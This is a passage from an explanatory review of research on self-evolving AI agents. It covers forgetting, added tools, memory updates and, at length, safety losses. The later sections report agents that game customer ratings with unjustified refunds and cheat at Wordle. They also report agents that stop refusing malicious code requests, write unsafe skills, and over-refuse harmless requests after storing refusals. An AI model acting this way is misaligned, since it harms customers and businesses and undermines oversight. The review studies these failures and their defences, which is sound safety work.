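$L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new tasks, $\Omega$ measures the disturbance, and $\lambda$ sets how much the disturbance counts. With $\lambda = 0$, only the error on the new tasks matters. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a large $\lambda$ limits forgetting. The proof uses calculus, so it assumes the agent state can change by tiny amounts, which is true of weights but not of sentences.

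For text, the penalty is more of a guiding idea than a number. When a model rewrites the workflow, its instructions include the original workflow's goals, output rules and precautions. The skill library merges related skills to free up space and protects those that have often been useful, and the memory protects entries with a good record.

| What the agent updates and what the test measures | Ordinary updates | With protection |
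|---|---|---|
| Workflow, simple tasks (GPT-5.1) | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Workflow, complex tasks (GPT-5.1) | 23.9% | 33.4% |
| Skills, algebra (GPT-5 nano) | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Skills, geometry (GPT-5 nano) | 58.9% | 59.3% |
| Weights, anatomy questions (Qwen3-0.6B) | 29.4% | 30.5% |

For memory, protection reduced the average retention gap from 2.3% to 0.7%. The workflow result is by far the largest, but based on the percentages, it probably amounts to about eight more simple tasks out of 68. The comparison includes only scores from after the updates, so it doesn't show how much either workflow had forgotten. The protected workflow also did better on complex tasks, so it may simply have been a better workflow, in which case only part of the 11-point difference comes from reduced forgetting.

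### When the agent gets new tools

An agent can get worse at old tasks when someone else changes its harness, even if its own state stays the same. Suppose the company gives the expense agent forty new tools for travel booking. The tool for hotel bills is still there, but the agent now has to find it in a longer list.

*EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks: EnterpriseOps-Gym, which simulates office work, and the harder Agents' Last Exam. Agents receive new tools, skills or specialist agents in three to six stages, starting with the most widely used. By the last stage, an average of 89% of the available tools are irrelevant to a given task.

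With no learning between stages, the worst relative declines on earlier tasks were 5.3% after adding tools, 4.0% after adding skills and 34.7% after adding specialist agents. The 34.7% decline was on Agents' Last Exam, where the agent with all the specialists passed only 4.2% of tasks, so the drop could be just a few tasks. On the office tasks, the new specialists rarely caused failures directly. More often, the agent stopped calling a specialist it had used successfully before.

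Extra tools also helped on the office tasks. An agent with all the tools passed 30.2% of them, compared with 26.0% when it had only the tools marked as necessary for each task, but it used almost three times as many tokens.

Ke and colleagues then let agents learn at each stage and carry their memory forward. The table compares raw records of past attempts with ReasoningBank's lessons and with MemToolAgent, a memory designed for tool use:

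| Memory | Office tasks | Agents' Last Exam | Tokens, office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 12.2% | 76M |
| Raw records | 33.0% | 7.9% | 125M |
| ReasoningBank | 36.9% | 11.1% | 151M |
| MemToolAgent | 38.6% | 10.1% | 148M |

Structured memory did better than raw records on both benchmarks, unlike in most of He and colleagues' tests. Ke and colleagues suggest that useful memories help an agent narrow its search through a long list of tools. In support of this, ReasoningBank's score on the office tasks fell to 30.3% when Ke and colleagues added full tool descriptions to its lessons. But the agents with structured memory used about twice as many tokens as the agent without memory, which was not given the extra tokens for retries. On Agents' Last Exam, which has 63 tasks, the agent without memory scored highest of these four, though it led ReasoningBank by less than one task.

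Remembering old tasks and learning new ones sometimes conflicted. On Agents' Last Exam, GEPA's revised prompts helped the agent retain its performance on earlier tool tasks, but learning at each stage lowered its score on that stage's new tasks by an average of 28.5% in relative terms. Again, scores this low mean that few tasks were involved. The benchmark adds tools but never changes or removes them, so the agents didn't have to deal with outdated lessons about tools.

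### When a user corrects the agent

A personal agent works for one user over many sessions, and some of what it remembers will go out of date when the user changes jobs, moves house or corrects a mistake. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents in 26 scenarios with 204 episodes. Each episode is a fresh session, and every test runs once with stored information and once without.

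In the agent framework Hermes, stored information raised the scores of all seven models by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. These gains are much larger than those on most web benchmarks, but the agents without memory were also at a greater disadvantage. A later task may depend on a preference that the user mentioned only once, which an agent without memory can't know. Gains were smaller, from 0.03 to 0.19, on tasks that reuse a procedure, where a capable model can often work out the steps again.

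In the update scenarios, the agent receives a correction to something it has stored and must use the new version in a later session. The Hermes framework scored 0.12 to 0.36 higher with memory than without it, depending on the model. The framework mattered as much as the model. With MiniMax-M2.7, memory raised nanobot's score by 0.37 and Hermes's by 0.12, but lowered Agent-Zero's by 0.13.

Xue and colleagues read through the weak runs and found that Hermes often recorded the user's correction in the notes of the current session, but in the next session read an older file or an unclear fragment of the conversation. It then repeated the answer the user had corrected.

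They built a modified version, Hermes+, that replaces the old value with the new one when a session ends. It also checks stored information before planning or acting, and has new ways of saving facts and procedures. The gain on update scenarios doubled to 0.24, although it varied more between runs. The overall gain rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, well within the variation between runs, and the overall score with memory stayed at 0.66. That score doesn't show that performance on procedures with memory on fell from 0.55 to 0.38, apparently because the changes that improved updating also damaged memory for procedures.

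The scenarios are synthetic and run separately, so a correction in one can't interfere with memories from another. A real assistant would keep all of these memories in the same store.

### When an old rule still applies

An agent should replace a phone number when it is corrected, but an old rule may still apply to some cases after a new one is introduced. For example, Finance's new breakfast rule might cover only trips that begin after 1 July. An employee who files a June trip in August still needs the old rule, and an agent that has overwritten it will get that report wrong.

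*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "state collapse" for what happens when an agent keeps only its latest memory and so loses rules that still hold for an older software release or another organisation. Its benchmark has tasks that change from version to version, covering computer terminals, software projects and user preferences. In one terminal task, the agent always has to publish the same web page, but successive versions change the folder, the permissions or the way the page goes live. In a preference task, a user who enjoys hard hikes gets injured, avoids hiking, and later takes up gentle walks.

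Agents averaged 39.6% on individual tasks. On the terminal tasks, they solved 43.6% of the versions but completed every version in only 21.5% of the chains. Completing a whole chain is always harder than solving one version, so this gap alone doesn't show that change confuses agents. If an agent had a 43.6% chance of solving each version and the results were independent, it would complete fewer than 2% of five-version chains. Success must therefore be concentrated in the easier chains.

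Xu and colleagues' remedy, EvoMem, keeps the latest memory and logs every revision to an old entry. Each log entry contains the old and new text, the date, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. For a new task, the agent retrieves relevant log entries along with its current memory. The expense agent would find both the current breakfast rule and a record that a different rule applied to trips before July.

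EvoMem raised the average score by 1.5 points on individual tasks and 3.7 points on whole chains. In the software tasks, it also reduced the share of attempts that broke something that had worked, from 9.1% to 6.3% across three models. The gains were largest on the terminal tasks, but the original terminal agent had no lasting memory, so any record of earlier versions might have helped it, even without a log of changes.

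The preference questions are a fairer test of the log because both agents used A-Mem as their memory. On these questions, EvoMem raised the average score across eight models from 47.3% to 49.0%. By question type, it gained 5.2 points on questions about how a preference had changed over time but lost 0.9 points on those where two preferences conflicted. The log can keep both versions of a rule, but the agent still has to work out which one applies.

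## When learning makes an agent less safe

A shop's customer-service agent can answer questions, arrange exchanges and grant refunds. Customers rate each conversation from one to five, and the agent learns from the ratings. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The shop has none left, so the agent refunds her, and she rates the conversation a five. The agent saves a lesson: "Refunds lead to high ratings."

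The refund was right because the kettle was broken and the shop couldn't replace it, but the lesson includes neither condition. So the agent later refunds a man who changed his mind after six months and a woman who only asked how exchanges work. Suppose it granted 20 refunds in 200 conversations in March, all of them justified, and had an average rating of 4.1. In April it grants 70, of which 50 are unjustified, and its average rating, the only measure it learns from, rises to 4.6.

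Let $J$ be the average rating and $H$ the share of conversations in which the agent keeps to the shop's rules. The lesson raised $J$ but lowered $H$ from 100% to 75%. The feedback $f$ contains only the rating, so the update rule can't detect the drop in $H$, and a validation gate that compares ratings would accept the lesson. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that success on one task is evidence that an update is useful but doesn't by itself justify reusing it more widely.

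Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed a similar failure in a simulation. A service agent dealt with 100 simulated customers and recorded its ratings. Every ten rounds, it also received ten test queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

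They then tested seven models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, using hand-written memories in which a questionable action had earned the best scores. The models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average with the memories, and in none without them. In one run, the number of unsafe cases ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Because the memories were designed to mislead, these figures measure how readily models follow such memories, not how often agents form them.

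An agent can also keep using a shortcut once it has found one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to cheat. Three discovered how to cheat, often after several games, and a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

### Weights, memory, tools and workflow

Shao and colleagues looked for losses of safety in four parts of an agent: the model's weights, its memory, its tools, and its workflow. For three of these, they gave agents the same 160 requests for malicious code before and after the agents had learned from ordinary work:

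| What changed | Requests refused, before | Requests refused, after | Performance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, trained with Absolute Zero) | 31.3% | 0.6% | Mathematics: 54.0%, 72.6% |
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% | 54.4% | Software repairs: 46.0%, 60.0% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3% | 5.6% | Short programs: 81.6%, 93.3% |

An agent that stops refusing a harmful request doesn't always carry it out. The refusal rate of the agent with memory fell by 45 points, but the share of requests it carried out successfully rose by 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other two models had refused only about a third of the requests to begin with. Refusals also depend on the surrounding prompt. In a separate memory test, Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3% of the same requests before learning anything, ten points more than in the workflow test. The drops in the table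 are all much larger than this ten-point difference.

The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and chose one. It tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request could also be the most harmful. The puzzles used to train the model's weights contained nothing harmful either, but reinforcement learning on them lowered its score on another safety test from 70.5% to 63.5%. When Shao and colleagues instead trained the original model only on the correct solutions, the score fell to 52.3%. They suspect that the original safety training is shallow, so any further training for performance can overwrite it.

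In one example of tool reuse, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records and left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. In a separate test, agents worked on 25 pairs of tasks. They could build a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where carelessness could do harm. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In about half of those cases the tool itself was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The test didn't include agents that wrote a new tool for the second task, so it doesn't show that reuse made the agents less safe.

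### When all the experience is harmless

Adding memory also makes the prompt longer, which might weaken a model's caution regardless of what the memory contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this with agents that had learned only from harmless tasks. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser requests before learning and 51% with ReasoningBank's lessons. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38%. Four other models showed the same pattern, so length alone doesn't explain the change. But the extra text wasn't labelled as experience, and that label seemed to have its own effect in the earlier tampering tests.

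Lessons from successful work mostly describe how to get things done, and rarely when to stop. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and attributed most of them to this bias towards action. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lesson had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so those agents may have become better at carrying out harmful actions without becoming more willing to do so.

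*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, health records and finances. The assistant received feedback on task completion but not on safety. In the final tests, agents that had learned completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for paired agents that hadn't. The agents that had learned also failed the safety check on 316 of 720 tasks, while the paired agents failed it on none.

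That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the test procedure searched for tasks on which only the learning agent failed. Across all the task versions tried during the search, the learning agents failed 32.2% and the others 24.2%. This eight-point gap is a fairer figure, although those versions also came from a search for failures. Many of the failures occurred because agents left out conditions when they wrote tools or saved rules. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Others saved rules containing words like "always", which then took priority over an earlier safety instruction.

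### Unsafe skills that outlast the task

Experience supplied by an outsider can also corrupt what an agent learns. *Practice Makes Unsafe* measures how far the damage spreads when some of an agent's tasks are harmful. Its benchmark has 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. Blocks of three harmful tasks alternate with blocks of three related harmless ones, and the agent updates its skills after each block. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session. Only the skill library carries over from task to task, so any lasting change in behaviour must come from the skills.

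The tests covered 21 combinations of an agent and a learning method, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. A skill does harm in the final session only if the agent writes it, retrieves it and follows it. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them and 15 did harm, though some of the 15 did so in only one or two tasks out of 75. Agents using the learning method EvoSkill did harm in 25% to 31% of the final tasks. Agents using SkillOpt did no harm in those tasks, but for one agent SkillOpt had written broad unsafe skills that the agent never retrieved.

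Most of the harm came from harmful experience. Agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks on average, compared with 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the harmful ones in training. Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect from harmless experience, but they tested their agents with harmful requests. In two combinations studied more closely, just three harmful tasks raised average harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%.

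### Checking updates before they take effect

The same paper tests SafeEvolve, which checks skills at two points. When the agent writes a skill, a model looks for unsafe passages and deletes or narrows them. When the agent later uses the skill, the harness records any harm that follows and retires skills with a bad record. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, keeps a repair only if the skill still works on a set of harmless tasks. The table gives results from the final session for one agent, OpenClaw, averaged over two learning methods:

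| Protection | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper, an existing security tool | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw, an existing security tool | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the least harm but reduced useful work by 12.7 points. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of that loss, but SecureClaw did slightly better than it did on both measures. With 150 tasks per row, the three safest options differ by only one or two harmful tasks, so the loss of completed work is the better basis for choosing among them. All of these protections did little to reduce agents' success on the harmful tasks themselves, which was 66% to 69% with protection and 70% without.

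Reading an update may not reveal its side effects. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programs that reach a goal in the same number of steps with the same score, although one of them knocks sushi off a conveyor belt. The method looks for an alternative to the proposed update that gets the same score but behaves differently, then runs both from the same starting state and asks a model which is less safe. For the refund lesson, a useful alternative would be "Refund broken goods that we can't replace", if it earned the same ratings on the test conversations.

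In simple grid puzzles, Duan and colleagues followed 464 programs through ten rounds of self-modification. Without the new comparison check, 30.4% became less safe at some point. A model that judged each update in isolation reduced this to 10.8%, and the comparison check reduced it to 0.4% while keeping 89.6% of the safe updates. The benefit was much smaller for written memories in customer-service conversations, where the agent broke the rules in 34 of 176 conversations instead of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent also safely completed slightly more tasks, so there was no sign that the check hurt performance. The method can try every program in a small puzzle, but it can't try every possible wording of a memory.

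### Cheaper warnings and protected weights

A warning of a sentence or two is easy to add to the prompt, and it reduces unsafe behavior without eliminating it. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, unsafe actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4% in the cases with misleading memories. The coding agent refused 66.9% of malicious requests, up from 54.4%, and still solved 60% of its software problems. However, it had refused 99.4% before it had a memory. A similar warning in the evolved workflow raised refusals only from 5.6% to 13.1%.

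Storing examples of refusals also helped in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but the agents then began refusing harmless requests. Das and colleagues instead trained a monitor to read an agent's reasoning and block dangerous responses. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked less well when the danger was inside a tool, because the reasoning could look harmless while the tool leaked data.

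Repairing the weights after training has had limited success. Shao and colleagues trained one Absolute Zero model on a thousand examples of safe behaviour, which raised its safety score from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below the original 64.0%. Protecting the weights during training looks more promising. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that cause a model to refuse harmful requests, and penalises changes to them. Ordinary self-training lowered the safety score of Qwen3-4B from 99.0% to 69.9%. With the penalty, the score stayed above 95%, and the model's abilities improved as much as they did without it. But the method protects only these refusals, so it wouldn't stop an agent from granting an unnecessary refund.

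### Safety tests and rollback

Shao and colleagues also propose a separate safety test for every update, a permanent log of changes, and rollback to the last version known to be safe. They didn't test these proposals, but their refund simulation suggests that regular tests would help, since a check every ten rounds revealed the collapse. A test with few cases can still miss a subtler change. If an agent acts unsafely in 10% of cases, ten independent test cases will miss the problem about 35% of the time. Tang and colleagues' admission test uses cases chosen to break a lesson, which should expose a missing condition faster than random cases would.

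Detecting unsafe skills early limits the damage. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, agents that met the harmful tasks first did harm in 40.7% of the harmless tasks during training, compared with 19.8% when the harmful tasks came last. An unsafe skill learned early can affect more later tasks.

Rollback has even less evidence behind it. Duan and colleagues' design saves the agent's state before each update and restores it after a violation, but they switched rollback off for the ten-round test, so the results don't measure its effect. The shop could instead delete only the refund lesson and keep what the agent has learned since, but it would have to find any later lessons based on the deleted one.

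*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that rollback restores an agent's configuration but can't undo everything the agent has done in the outside world. If the shop restores the March version of its agent, the unjustified refunds will stop, but the shop will already have paid 50 of them. Shao and colleagues' proposals include human approval for high-stakes actions, which could have stopped some of those payments.
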